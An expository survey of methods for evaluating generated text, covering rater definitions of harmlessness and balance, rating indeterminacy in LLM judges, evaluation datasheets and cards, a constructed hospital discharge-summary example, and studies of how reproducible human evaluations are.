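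Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chose not to define harmlessness for their raters. Chehbouni and colleagues say this choice was explicitly meant to encourage diversity. According to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the group collected the ratings by having crowdworkers write prompts that were likely to draw harmful responses from a model, and then choose whichever of two responses they considered more harmless.

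Leaving the word undefined makes sense if the aim is to learn what people object to. It lets each rater apply their own standard, but it can't include the standards of people who aren't among the raters. Chehbouni and colleagues cite later work by Kirk and colleagues showing that preference datasets still tend to reflect Western and majority perspectives.

Ratings can depend heavily on who gives them. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite a study by Patton and colleagues of social media posts, in which annotators who were familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not. A definition might have reduced that disagreement, but it could not have given the unfamiliar annotators the knowledge they lacked.

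Even when raters are diverse, the final score can hide their disagreements. Bai and colleagues summarised crowdworkers' preferences between models partly as Elo scores, which come from the system for ranking chess players. Suppose 80% of raters always find Model X more harmless than Model Y, and the other 20% always find the opposite. If a randomly chosen rater makes each comparison, X wins 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. X would have the same lead if all the raters agreed and X gave the more harmless response to 80% of the prompts, so the score would not show whether a fifth of the raters consistently found X more harmful.

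Researchers who want diverse judgements have to preserve them as well as collect them. They can publish the question they asked, state that they deliberately left harmlessness undefined, describe the raters and release the individual ratings. They can also tell raters whose standpoint to take without defining harm, for example by asking which response would do more harm to people in the rater's own community. If they leave harmlessness undefined, however, they can't present the score as a measure of something specific, such as the absence of dangerous instructions.

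### Texts with more than one reasonable rating

Sometimes a single rater sees two defensible answers. Suppose an article about a minister mentions two accusations, and the summary says only that "the minister denied the accusation". A careful rater asked whether the summary is misleading might accept either yes or no. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise because the rater lacks context or the definition is incomplete.

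Most evaluations use forced choice, in which the rater must pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. Which format is used can change which LLM judge looks best.

Suppose people consider 20 of 100 summaries plainly misleading, 50 plainly not misleading and 30 open to either answer. When forced to choose, they give those 30 the benefit of the doubt and answer "no". Two judges behave as follows:

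- *Judge A* sorts all 100 summaries into the same three groups as the people do, but when forced to choose, it answers "yes" for the 30 open cases.
- *Judge B* sees no open cases. It calls 15 of the plainly misleading summaries misleading and everything else not misleading.

| What the developers compare with people's answers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| One forced answer per summary | 70% agreement | 95% agreement |
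| Whether "misleading" is a reasonable answer | 100% agreement | 65% agreement |

A news app that wanted to block every summary readers could reasonably call misleading would need Judge A. If its developers validated the judges by forced choice, they would pick Judge B, which would let through 35 of the 50 summaries they wanted to block.

More forced-choice ratings would not solve the problem. If 80% of raters answer "no", they may all think "no" is the only reasonable answer, or many of them may also have been willing to say "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can work out the response sets from forced answers only if the task is fully specified, meaning it tells raters what to do when several answers seem right.

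Guerdan and colleagues compared the two ways of selecting judges on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In a toxic-comment task from an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small came closest to people's decisions about which comments to filter but ranked second to last under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice but was 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small.

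The human response sets in these experiments came from a model, because the existing datasets contained only forced answers. The researchers varied the chance that a person who gave one answer, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the other. They took the range of values from the LLM judges, which they could ask for both forced answers and response sets. The results therefore show how badly the standard method could mislead, but not how often it does. The best forced-choice measure compares the spread of people's answers with the spread of the judge's. When the chance of accepting both answers was below about 20% to 30%, this measure selected judges that were nearly as good.

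Rating indeterminacy is also partly an argument for definitions. When a vague definition causes it, the first remedy Guerdan and colleagues recommend is to specify the task more fully, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, researchers can collect response sets, although this may be more work for raters. In the experiments, collecting both forced answers and response sets for 100 texts was enough to correct most of the error in a larger set of forced answers. The method works only when raters choose from a limited list of answers, not when they give a continuous score.

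A fuller definition can't supply missing context, however, and it may settle borderline cases in a way that suits one use but not another. A children's news site might hold back every doubtful summary, while a research archive might keep them all. Guerdan and colleagues want whoever uses the scores to make that choice, which they can do only if the ratings show which cases were doubtful.

### Contested concepts

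People would still disagree about some concepts after reading every output and supplying all the context. Political scientists have this problem with democracy. One definition requires only that a country hold competitive elections, while another also requires it to protect civil liberties. A country that holds competitive elections but imprisons journalists would score well on the first definition and badly on the second, and better data collection would not make the two scores agree.

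Wallach and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Evaluators want to measure concepts like stereotyping and harm, which are abstract and contested in much the same way as democracy. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state the definition of a concept separately from the instrument used to measure it.

Two editors at the news app might both want "balanced" summaries of an article about a strike. One thinks this means giving the union and the company equal space, while the other thinks it means giving each claim as much space as the evidence for it deserves. If official statistics support the union's wage figures and contradict the company's, a summary that divides its space equally will satisfy only the first editor.

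If the developers ask an LLM judge to rate balance from 1 to 5, neither editor can tell which meaning the score reflects. They may argue about the model or the wording of the prompt when their disagreement is about journalism. Once the definition is written down, the editors, readers, union members and the company can debate it directly. People who understand rating and statistics can separately debate whether counting sentences is a good way to measure equal space, without first settling what balance is.

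Separating the two arguments doesn't resolve either. Whoever pays for the evaluation can still choose the definition and ignore the objections. A written definition may also gain authority because other teams find it convenient to reuse. Scoring the outputs under both definitions is a partial safeguard. If the same version of the summariser scores highest each time, the editors can agree on which version to use without agreeing on what balance means. If different versions score highest, the choice depends on the editors' values, and reporting a single "balance" score would hide that.

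Defining quality is also harder to separate from judging outputs in practice than on paper, because people may have to apply a definition and then revise it to find out what they mean by it. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study did this.

### Criteria drawn from readers' ratings

Evaluators can also find out which qualities readers notice and base the criteria on those. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) tried this with machine translations and summaries. "Quality of experience" is a term from telecommunications for how much a service delights or annoys its users.

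The study began with two lists of about 40 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated", one for translations and one for summaries. A small trial reduced each list to about 20 pairs. Native German speakers then rated 45 translations and 40 summaries by moving a slider from 0 to 6 between the two adjectives in each pair. In all, 350 people completed the translation survey and 425 completed the summary survey. They did not know that machines had written the texts.

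The researchers used factor analysis to find pairs that readers tended to rate alike, and dropped the pairs that did not fit clearly into one group. Eight pairs remained for each kind of text, in four groups:

| Text | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Translations | Precision, complexity, grammaticality, transparency |
| Summaries | Linguistic logic, complexity, clarity, predictability |

Complexity was the only dimension in both lists. Even the same adjective could belong to different dimensions in different tasks. In translations, readers' ratings of "unambiguous" correlated with their ratings of "precise" and "complete", so Pham and colleagues made it part of precision. In summaries, it formed its own dimension, which they called clarity. This supports defining criteria separately for each task.

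In a second survey, new participants rated texts on only four adjective pairs, one for each dimension. Their ratings correlated with the earlier ones at around 0.8, so the dimensions are fairly repeatable, at least for these kinds of text.

The four dimensions came only partly from the readers, because researchers and linguists chose the adjectives, mostly to match errors they had already found in the texts. Readers could not add a quality that was missing from the list. Readers were also told to disregard content as far as possible, so a well-written summary with a false claim could score well on all four dimensions, and accuracy was unlikely to emerge as a separate dimension.

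The researchers also had to decide what each group of adjectives meant. The largest group for translations and the largest for summaries both contained "precise" and "complete", but they named one precision and the other linguistic logic. For each kind of text, two of the four dimensions each rest on a single pair of adjectives. Factor analysis shows that readers rated these pairs differently from the other adjectives, but it reveals little about what readers understood them to mean. Pham and colleagues describe their approach as deriving dimensions from users' ratings instead of specifying them beforehand. More accurately, readers selected and grouped adjectives from a list that experts had specified.

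The news developers could also ask readers to explain in their own words why one summary was better than another, and take the adjectives from their answers. They would still have to choose the readers, group the answers and write the definitions.

### A universal definition and a stated one

When a team publishes the definition it used for an evaluation, others can interpret the scores and object to the definition. The team need not claim that its wording of coherence or harmlessness suits every task and audience, and much of the case against fixing definitions is a case against that universal claim.

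The strongest argument against a universal definition is that some concepts are contested, and adopting one definition would settle by convention a question on which reasonable people differ. But this is also the strongest reason for researchers to state the definition they use, because people can't dispute a meaning they have to guess. Legitimate disagreement among raters is another reason not to impose one meaning on everyone. It is a reason to leave a term undefined only when the aim is to collect the raters' own views, and researchers can then state that they left it open.

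Criteria drift is a problem for both universal and team-specific definitions if nobody may revise them. It is worse for a universal definition, because the people writing it would have to foresee the outputs of systems that don't yet exist, and every revision would affect every team that had adopted it. A single team can revise its own definition after a pilot and report which version it used.

Some texts can reasonably receive more than one rating. This undermines any definition, whether universal or stated by a team, under which each text has exactly one correct rating. A team can avoid this problem by saying how raters should handle borderline cases. A universal definition would have to use the same rule for those cases on the children's site and in the research archive.

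These objections largely don't apply to QCET's standard names, because the names fix what a word refers to and leave each team to decide which qualities matter. A team that adopts a name still has to decide what counts as a borderline case and whether the entry's wording suits its readers.

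## What evaluation datasheets and cards ask researchers to record

A team that states its own definition of coherence still has to decide what else to record about its evaluation, and in how much detail. Several groups have published lists, forms and sets of questions to guide researchers. Most cover what the raters saw, but few cover why the team chose a criterion, and none has a question about systems the team discarded before anyone rated them.

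### The minimum list

Howcroft and colleagues ended their survey of human evaluation with a list of the least that a paper should report. It has six items in three groups:

- *System:* the task, and the input and output, with examples.
- *Criterion:* its name and its definition.
- *Operationalisation:* the instrument, such as a ranking or a rating scale with its possible values, and the exact instructions, prompts and questions.

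Researchers should state whether the output comes directly from the system or from a later processing step. If a script corrects the spelling before raters see the text, the ratings apply to the system and the script together. A citation can replace a written definition if readers can easily tell which aspect of the text the researchers meant to evaluate. The full instructions should go in an appendix because anyone repeating the experiment will need them.

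The list leaves out the number of raters and outputs, although the survey's introduction mentions both among the details that papers omit. A paper could satisfy all six items without reporting that it used only two raters and ten texts. Readers would then know what the researchers tried to measure, but not how far to trust the result.

Howcroft and colleagues planned to develop the list into a full checklist. It would follow the example of model cards, which describe a machine-learning model and its intended uses, and datasheets, which do the same for a dataset.

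### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

Shimorina and Belz (2021) published a much longer form in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*. The datasheet, known as HEDS, is for any experiment in which people evaluate a language-processing system, and it uses multiple-choice questions where possible so that answers are easy to compare. It has five sections:

1. The paper, its supporting materials and a contact.
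2. The system's input, output, task and languages.
3. The sample of outputs, the evaluators and the experimental design.
4. The quality criteria, with a fresh copy of the section for each one.
5. Ethics, including committee approval and personal data.

Each form covers one experiment, in which people evaluate a set of comparable systems under a single design. If researchers have to describe two different procedures in the same answer, they need two forms.

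The fourth section has 17 questions. Six classify the criterion and the evaluation mode using the properties that Belz and colleagues proposed in 2020. The other eleven cover how the researchers obtained the scores, including the criterion's name, its definition, the scale, the exact wording shown to raters during each judgement, and the method for turning responses into reported scores.

For the question about the definition, researchers must copy the definition they gave to evaluators. If a team defines coherence carefully in its paper but shows evaluators only the word "coherence", it must record that it gave no definition. This is sensible, because evaluators can only apply what they have read. But the form has no separate place for the researchers' own definition, so readers can't compare the two, as they would need to do to judge content validity.

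### How the datasheet changed

The second version drew on researchers' experience of using the form in a 2021 exercise on repeating published evaluations. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) reports that most questions were straightforward, but completing the form took considerable effort. People struggled with the question about statistical power, which is the chance that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size. Few researchers in the field had calculated it before. Gehrmann and colleagues checked 48 papers from 2021 for a power analysis and found none.

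The section on quality criteria caused more fundamental trouble. Shimorina and Belz thought they had explained it too little, so version 2.0 gives more background and more examples. For instance, it adds usefulness and task completion to coherence, which was the first version's only example of a criterion that concerns both form and content.

Belz and Thomson (2024) printed the whole form for the third version in *HEDS 3.0* and explained the changes in the published paper of the same name (Belz and Thomson, 2025). They mainly wanted people to complete the form more consistently. They split questions that asked for several things at once, because users could answer one part and overlook the rest.

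| Earlier question | Questions in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| What kind of evaluators took part? | Were they experts in the domain? Did they receive payment? Did the researchers already know any of them? Were any of the researchers among them? |
| What is the sample's statistical power? | What was the method? What was the result? Where is the code? |
| What did evaluators see? | Where can readers view the form or interface? What types of information did it show? |
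| Did evaluators agree with one another and with themselves? | Separate questions on the method and the score for each kind of agreement |
| What name did evaluators see for the criterion? | What name did they see? What is the standard name for it? |

A web tool replaced the original online form. It counts blank fields and exports the answers either as an appendix for a paper or as a file that a computer can compare with others. Shimorina and Belz counted 29 questions about the experiment and 17 about each criterion in version 2.0, or 63 for a study of two criteria. They planned a shorter version that would take half the effort. The full form has since grown to 41 questions about the experiment and 21 about each criterion in version 3.0, or 83 for the same study, though many are quick to answer.

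The question about the standard name matters most for definitions, but both papers omit it from their lists of changes. To answer it, researchers match their criterion to an entry in a standard set such as QCET. If their materials conflict, they give priority to the question raters answered, followed by the interface, the definition, the training and finally the name. Two teams that both reported "accuracy" could use this mapping to check whether they had assessed the same thing.

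The QCET entry won't always settle the form's questions about the criterion's properties, although Belz and Thomson expect it to settle these too. QCET has four frames of reference, including comparison with target texts, while the form still has three. The form also gives coherence as an example of a criterion for form and content together, whereas QCET lists it under content.

Another small change makes missing definitions easier to notice. In the earlier versions, researchers who gave raters no definition entered "N/A", which could suggest that the experiment didn't need one. They now enter "no definition given".

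The form classifies counts as objective under evaluation mode. Its first two versions stated that repeating an objective assessment always yields the same result, which version 3.0 changed to "should yield". The news developers' method counts breaks between sentences, but each count depends on a series of judgements, so two teams using the method could still reasonably tick different boxes for evaluation mode.

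Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form as part of preregistration, in which researchers file their design before collecting data. The design should then stay fixed, although researchers may update facts such as the final number of evaluators. This fits the advice to let criteria change during a pilot and keep them fixed afterward. But the form describes only the final design, so it has no place to record an earlier definition or why researchers abandoned it.

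### Cards for LLM judges

HEDS is a form for experiments with human evaluators. For LLM judges, Chehbouni and colleagues published *LLJ Cards* in September 2026, with 45 questions on five cards:

| Card | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | Application, task, texts to be judged, people involved |
| Evaluation criteria | 9 | Concept, criteria, limitations |
| Prototyping | 9 | Test set, prompts and models tried, changes made |
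| Pipeline | 10 | Final model, prompt and scoring method |
| Evaluation | 8 | Evidence of validity, limitations, possible harms |

The cards follow Adcock and Collier's route from concept to score. A team completes the card on criteria before it chooses an instrument, because Chehbouni and colleagues don't want a judge's capabilities to determine what the team measures. Nothing on that card is specific to language models, so a team that uses human raters could complete it too.

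Its nine questions begin with the concept. The team states what it is trying to evaluate, describes what desirable behaviour would look like, and considers whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all. Some evaluations ought to fail this last check. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of researchers who apply psychological tests designed for people to language models and draw conclusions from the answers without first working out what the psychological concept would mean for a model.

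The team then lists its criteria with their definitions and explains how it selected and validated them. Chehbouni and colleagues prefer definitions from earlier expert work to new ones. A team evaluating summaries, for example, could start from Mani's 2001 division of summary quality into informativeness and acceptability. If a definition depends on the task, the team must also say whether anyone has validated it for the current task. This matters for borrowed definitions because a definition of informativeness written for news may fit medical records poorly.

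The question about validation is the hardest to answer well, and the card sets no standard for an adequate answer. A team could cite three papers that used the same definition, which would show that the definition is popular but not that it is valid. A test on texts with one known fault would be better evidence. Readers of a completed card must check which kind of evidence the team offers.

The last two questions on the card concern what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect. In answer to the first, the news developers might write that their definition of coherence doesn't cover contradictions between sentences. The second is easy to answer vaguely. "Our criteria reflect the values of the research team" would be true of almost any evaluation, whereas "Two editors chose the criteria, and no readers took part" describes a specific choice that people can object to. The context card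 includes a related question about the background of the people running the evaluation, including their training and, where relevant, their nationality, race, gender or class.

Chehbouni and colleagues deliberately leave out the background concept (everything that people mean by a word), so the cards have no specific place to record a meaning that a team considered and rejected. Rejected meanings would be worth recording for contested words such as "balanced", over which the two news editors disagreed.

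The pipeline card covers details that papers on LLM judges often omit. Some papers name the judge only as "ChatGPT", although the model behind that name has changed many times. On the card, researchers record the exact model version, the date they accessed it, the settings, their reason for choosing that model, and the final prompt. They also record how they compute the final score and why they report results that way.

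The scoring method can change a result considerably. In one method that Chehbouni and colleagues describe, the judge chooses between two texts by answering "1" or "2". The researchers take the log probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and convert them into a preference:

P(text 1) = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

Suppose the judge's probability of preferring the new summariser is 0.55 on each of 100 articles. With the same judge and prompt, the developers will report a 55% preference for the new summariser if they average the probabilities, but a 100% win rate if they count the more probable answer as a win.

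The team uses the prototyping card to report which models and prompts it tried, whether it altered the criteria after tuning the judge, and when it decided to stop. The evaluation card then covers evidence that the judge works in this setting, the harm a wrong result could cause, and how the evaluation's social impact compares with that of the alternatives.

### A short checklist and a long report

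Yang and colleagues offer a much shorter, six-item checklist, which they wrote after surveying evaluation trends. Two items concern the choice of metric. For open-ended text, researchers should acknowledge that matching the words of a single reference penalises valid paraphrases, and should treat metrics such as BLEU as secondary. They should also include a metric that compares meaning, such as BERTScore or COMET. Two more items concern construct validity. Researchers should name the criterion each metric is meant to measure and check that its formula suits that criterion, so they shouldn't use ROUGE to support a claim about logical coherence. The last two concern LLM judges. Researchers should validate a judge against people on each criterion, and keep human experts where the judge is unreliable or the criterion is sensitive.

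Much of this is advice in the form of questions, and a team could tick every box without leaving readers a record of its evaluation. The item on naming a criterion also does not require a definition. Yang and colleagues suggest "We use QAFactEval to measure factuality" as a model answer. QAFactEval checks whether a summary is consistent with its source, so a reader who takes "factuality" to mean truth would misunderstand the score whenever the source is wrong.

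Still, this item addresses an omission. HEDS records how researchers obtained human scores, and the judge cards include the reason for choosing a model, but only the checklist requires researchers to connect each automatic metric to a criterion. Most of the papers in the survey by Yang and colleagues did not do this.

Gehrmann and colleagues propose an evaluation report that would form part of a system's model card. They care more about when a system fails than about which system has the highest average. The report would combine results from several datasets, several metrics and a documented human evaluation, and add an analysis of specific errors such as invented facts. It would also include tests on altered or unusual inputs, such as text with spelling mistakes or in a dialect, or articles about a topic absent from the system's training data.

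They want such reports to tell users what to expect. In their example, a user would learn that a news summariser's quality drops by 20%, give or take 5 points, on articles about COVID-19. The 20% comes from BLEURT, a trained metric that compares outputs with references, so the user would still need the named criterion from Yang and colleagues' checklist to know which quality had dropped.

Gehrmann and colleagues read 66 papers from 2021 to see how far researchers already followed their advice. Only 20 gave any reason for their choice of metrics. Of the 49 papers with human evaluation that they assessed on this point, 40 documented the study's set-up. Gehrmann and colleagues did not require a definition of each criterion, and they acknowledge that this made their figure look more positive. Howcroft and colleagues' results look much worse.

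They also recommend releasing the outputs themselves, which only two of 65 papers had done for the test set. Released outputs can partly make up for poor documentation, because if a paper reports "accuracy" without defining it, other researchers can score the same texts under their own definition.

### A discharge summary with and without a record

In this constructed example, a hospital system reads the record of a patient's stay and drafts the discharge summary, the letter sent afterwards to the patient's general practitioner (GP). The developers compare two versions, G and H. A typical paper might report the evaluation like this: "Clinicians rated 100 summaries from each version for fluency and accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Version G scored 4.6 and 4.4, and Version H scored 4.5 and 4.2."

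Readers would conclude that Version G is slightly better on both criteria. The next table shows what a full record might contain for accuracy alone. Fluency would need its own definition, question and scoring rule.

| Step | What the team records | Choice that becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The GP uses the summary to continue treatment. A hospital doctor checks it before sending it. | The readers are doctors, not patients |
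| Goal | Give the GP a correct list of medicines | Medicines come before diagnoses and appointments |
| Definition | The summary lists every medicine that the patient should take, and every one that the hospital stopped, as in the record | Omissions count as errors, and the record counts as correct |
| Origin of the criterion | Three hospital doctors chose it after reading past complaints from GPs | No GPs or patients helped to choose |
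| Early reading | Two developers read 20 summaries from each of six versions, knowing which was which. They dropped one that invented appointments. | An informal impression removed a version |
| Gate | The two versions with the highest ROUGE scores, out of the remaining five, went to the raters | Similarity to the wording of doctors' own summaries decided which versions people rated |
| Pilot | Raters first scored accuracy from 1 to 5, and disagreed about summaries that left out stopped medicines. The team added these to the definition and changed the task to counting errors. | The definition and the scale changed after people had seen outputs |
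| Sample | 100 randomly chosen adult stays on general wards | Nobody tested children's doses |
| Raters | Four hospital doctors from outside the project, two for each summary | The raters are not the intended readers |
| Exact question | "Compare the summary with the record. How many medicines are missing, added, or wrong in name, dose or frequency?" | A trivial error counts as much as a dangerous one |
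| Scoring rule | A summary passes if neither doctor finds an error. The score is the percentage that pass. | One error is as bad as four |
| Reason for the rule | A single wrong dose can harm a patient | The team put safety ahead of average accuracy |
| Known omissions | Mistakes already in the record, and what GPs do after reading the summary | A high score does not show that patients are safer |

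The scoring rule could reverse the result. Suppose each summary should list eight medicines, so each version has 800 entries to get right. Version G makes 16 errors, each in a different summary. Version H makes 24 errors, four in each of six summaries.

| Scoring rule | Version G | Version H | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of entries that are correct | 98% | 97% | G |
| Percentage of summaries without an error | 84% | 94% | H |

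Recording the rule lets readers discuss whether it suits the intended use. A hospital doctor checks each summary before it goes out, and would probably notice four wrong medicines more easily than one. This is another reason to prefer Version H, though the hospital would have to test whether this is true of its doctors. Readers of a typical paper can't raise the question, because the paper mentions neither the doctor's check nor how the errors are distributed.

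The rule about two doctors also reflects a choice to miss fewer errors at the risk of failing more correct summaries. Suppose that each doctor independently misses 20% of the summaries that contain an error, and wrongly finds an error in 5% of those that don't. Using two doctors instead of one would reduce the share of faulty summaries that pass from 20% to 4%, because both would have to miss the error. But the share of correct summaries that fail would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. This trade is reasonable for medicines, where missing an error is worse than having to check a summary again, but it would make less sense for spelling.

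The gate raises the same doubt as the news developers' ROUGE step. If doctors' own summaries tend to leave out stopped medicines, ROUGE could have eliminated the version that best met the team's final definition. The team could find out by asking the doctors to check a small sample from each of the three eliminated versions.

If an LLM judge replaced the doctors, the team could keep the same goal, definition and known omissions. In the line about raters, it would record the model's version, settings and date of access, and it would replace the exact question with the full prompt. It would also add a comparison of the judge's counts with doctors' counts on some of the summaries.

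### What the templates leave out

No single template would have prompted the hospital team to write the whole record. The comparison below covers eight items from the record. "Partly" means that a template covers something close to the item or mentions it only in the accompanying advice.

| Item | Howcroft list | HEDS 3.0 | Judge cards | Yang checklist | Gehrmann report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
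| Intended use | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the model card |
| Criterion definition | Yes | Yes, as raters saw it | Yes | Partly: name only | Partly |
| Exact prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Reason for the metric | No | No | Partly: reason for the model | Partly: fit with the criterion | Partly: in the advice |
| Informal inspection | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gating | No | No | No | No | No |
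| Changes after piloting | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Known omissions | No | No | Yes | Partly: weaknesses of metrics and judges | Partly: the system's limitations |

The last column is the least certain because Gehrmann and colleagues sketch a report rather than provide a form. The report would state who carried out the human evaluation, what they evaluated, and how and where. A team could include the definition and the prompt there or leave them out.

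HEDS includes questions related to some of the missing items. Its question about the task explicitly excludes the application domain, so a system that summarises hospital records and one that summarises football reports could have the same entry. Researchers must declare whether any of them acted as evaluators, but this covers only the formal experiment, not any reading of outputs beforehand. They also describe how they selected outputs for the sample, but not how they selected the systems that produced them.

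A team with human raters can fill several of these gaps by combining HEDS with the judge cards' questions on context, criteria and changes. The combination still has no specific place to record informal inspection or gating, both of which Zhou and colleagues had asked practitioners to disclose. Chehbouni and colleagues cite that work but include neither. Their closest question is about the limitations of the evaluation, which covers anything the team excluded from the analysis. A conscientious team might mention a discarded system there, but it would have to do so unprompted.

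HEDS has no questions about what researchers read informally or which systems they dropped, probably because many of its questions come from the scheme that Howcroft and colleagues used to annotate published papers, which seldom mention either. The form also covers only a single experiment, and researchers usually make both decisions before it starts.

Two more questions would be enough to cover them:

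- Who read outputs before the formal evaluation, how many did they read, did they know which system had produced each one, and what did they decide as a result?
- Which systems did the team exclude before the formal evaluation, and on the basis of what score or impression?

The hospital team could answer both from the lines on early reading and the gate, if someone had written those lines when the team made the decisions.

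## Whether better documentation has made evaluations comparable

A record as full as the hospital team's would let other doctors rerun the evaluation and see whether they reached the same result. Researchers have tried to rerun published human evaluations, but missing information stopped most attempts before anyone had rated a text.

### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, set out to learn what makes a human evaluation more or less reproducible. They planned to have two labs repeat each of a set of published experiments, first with new evaluators and then with further changes, such as a different number of evaluators. To find suitable experiments, they searched for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants" in papers published between 2018 and mid-2022 at ACL, a leading conference,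 and in the associated journal TACL.

The search found 177 papers. The researchers dropped 61, including papers that only discussed human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than $2,000 in payments to evaluators. They then emailed the remaining papers' authors.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable to repeat | 116 |
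| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| All details known for at least one experiment | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers came with enough public information for someone else to repeat the experiment. It was unclear in 59 papers how many people took part, and in 37 what kind of people they were. Authors who replied but couldn't help had most often left the post in which they did the work, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files. The researchers continued with 20 papers, but still had to ask more questions about 26 of the 28 experiments. Fifteen papers, 13% of the 116, remained at the end.

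The researchers chose six experiments to repeat and found problems in five of them. They list six problems:

- The paper reported wrong scores, which made systems look better or worse than they were.
- The number of items in the paper did not match the files.
- The researchers meant to randomise the order of items but did it incorrectly.
- The paper reported that evaluators did equal amounts of work, but the files showed very unequal amounts.
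- Some evaluators but not others faced improvised attention checks, and the researchers kept the earlier work of those who failed.
- The researchers combined judgements by picking a preferred evaluator instead of averaging.

A datasheet would not reliably expose all of these flaws. A team that wrongly believes it randomised the order will report that it did, and the mistake can be found only by checking the files. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but these came from authors who had kept their files and answered emails, so there is little reason to expect fewer flaws in the rest.

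Belz and colleagues abandoned their original plan and decided instead to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two labs run the new version. Comparing the two new runs shows whether a fully specified evaluation gives similar results twice, but it no longer shows whether the published result was right.

### How close repeated results come

The shared tasks ReproGen (2021 and 2022) and ReproNLP (2023 to 2025) have invited teams to repeat earlier evaluations. According to Belz and Thomson, the organisers complete a HEDS datasheet for the original study and participants complete one for the repeat, to ensure that the two studies have the same properties.

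The teams also need a common measure of how close two results are. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, with corrections for small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s** / *m*

Here *n* is the number of scores, *m* is their mean and *s** is their corrected standard deviation. If the rating scale doesn't start at 0, researchers first shift the scores so that it does.

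For example, a system by Yao and colleagues scored 4.71 for readability on a scale from 1 to 5, and 3.85 when the evaluation was repeated. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85, which have a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.608. Dividing the standard deviation by 0.798, the correction for two scores, gives 0.762. CV* is then 100 × 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28, or about 26.1. With two scores, CV* is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean.

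Belz considers values below about 12 good for human evaluations in which both teams assess the same outputs under the same conditions, and values below about 1 good for automatic metrics. By this standard, the readability scores were far apart. However, Belz based these limits on values reported in earlier reproduction studies, so "good" means good relative to those studies.

CV* also depends on whether high or low scores are better. If Yao and colleagues had asked how hard the text was to read, and evaluators had reversed their answers on the scale, the scores would have been 1.29 and 2.15. The gap between them would be the same, but the mean would be much lower, so CV* would be 119 instead of 26. Comparing CV* between a quality and its opposite would therefore be misleading.

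Most readers care more about which system won. For this, Belz uses *P*, the proportion of pairs of systems that come out in the same order in both experiments. The two measures can disagree completely, as two constructed repeats of the news developers' evaluation show:

| Repeat | New version | Old version | CV* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are harsher | 4.7, then 3.9 | 4.2, then 3.4 | 24 and 28 | 1 |
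| Versions are nearly equal | 4.2, then 4.1 | 4.1, then 4.2 | 3 and 3 | 0 |

In the first repeat, both scores fall sharply but the new version still wins, so the developers could trust the ranking. In the second, the winner changes but the scores barely move, so they could trust the approximate scores.

It is hard to say how often the original conclusions held across the shared tasks, because reproduction studies have usually reported success or failure, with each team applying its own standard, often without stating it. Belz says the combined results show "worryingly low levels of reproducibility", and notes that two repeats of the same experiment can differ greatly. *P* would allow a proper count, but only if teams report it consistently.

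Researchers' own experience is a rough substitute. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 149 language-processing and machine-learning researchers. Of the 120 who had tried to recreate someone else's work, three said they always got broadly the same results, 47 frequently, 56 sometimes and 14 less often. The answers are from memory and cover all kinds of research, including rerunning code, so they are not a success rate for human evaluations.

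### How much researchers disclose

To compare two evaluations, readers need at least the instructions that the raters received. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, searched 3,233 papers from three major conferences between 2020 and 2022. Of the 677 they identified as using human evaluation, 202 (29.84%) released their guidelines. That percentage may understate disclosure in NLG, because they counted only guidelines for generation tasks but seem to have included other kinds of papers in the 677.

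Four trained students then checked the 227 guidelines in those papers for defects. Two students read each guideline, and a third decided when they disagreed. The students found at least one defect in 77.09% of the guidelines, most commonly ambiguous descriptions of the task and unclear rating criteria. In an example that Ruan and colleagues constructed, raters have to rank summaries of film reviews for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence, but the guideline doesn't explain these terms or specify whether to compare the summaries with the reviews or with a human-written summary.

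The 77% of guidelines that Ruan and colleagues found defective includes those with lesser faults, such as not telling raters what to do about a tie or not explaining the annotation software, so it is not the share that would produce wrong results. Even so, if about 30% of papers release guidelines and 23% of those guidelines have no defect, only about 7% of papers release a guideline without defects.

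The rate of about half that Mei and colleagues found for 2024 and 2025 may not be an improvement on 30%, because they used a more lenient test and covered only longer texts. They also checked for 20 details and expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of them. Very few studies stated their statistical confidence or calculated the necessary sample size.

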